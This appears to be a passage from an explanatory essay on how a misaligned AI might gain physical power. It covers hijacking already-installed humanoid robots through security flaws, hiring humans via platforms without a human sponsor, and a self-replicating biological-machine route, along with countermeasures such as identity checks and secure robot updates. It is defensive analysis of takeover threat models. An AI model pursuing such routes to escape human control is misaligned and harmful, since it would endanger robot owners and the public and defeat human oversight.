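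Robots will take over particular jobs before they replace people in general, as drones and driverless cars have begun to do. More capable machines in warehouses, shops and homes would give an attacker robots to use that other people had already bought, installed and charged. Two companies, AgiBot and Unitree, made about three-quarters of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, by Smart Analytics Global's count, so a flaw like the one researchers found in Unitree's robots in 2025 could expose a large share of the world's humanoids at once. According to TechRepublic, the United States now generally refuses import approval to new foreign-made advanced robots, but models it had already approved can stay on sale.

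Better protection could change this order. If marketplaces and payment companies had to link every agent to an identifiable person, a misaligned AI without a human sponsor would find it much harder to hire anyone. Governments could introduce such a rule faster than industry could build a million robots, but it would work only if most platforms applied it and stolen identities became harder to buy. Robot makers have more time because there are still few robots, and designing secure updates and physical limits into new ones is cheaper than recalling old ones. If identity checks improved quickly and robot security did not, it could become easier for an AI to hijack machines than to hire people.

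A scientific breakthrough could change the order. Cotra thinks it is hard to rule out that superintelligent AI in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research and produce small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. AI could then become self-sufficient without hundreds of millions of robots. Lee thinks this could take decades of work on a different kind of technology. If AI took this route, tracking robot shipments would give little warning, and people would need to watch laboratories instead.
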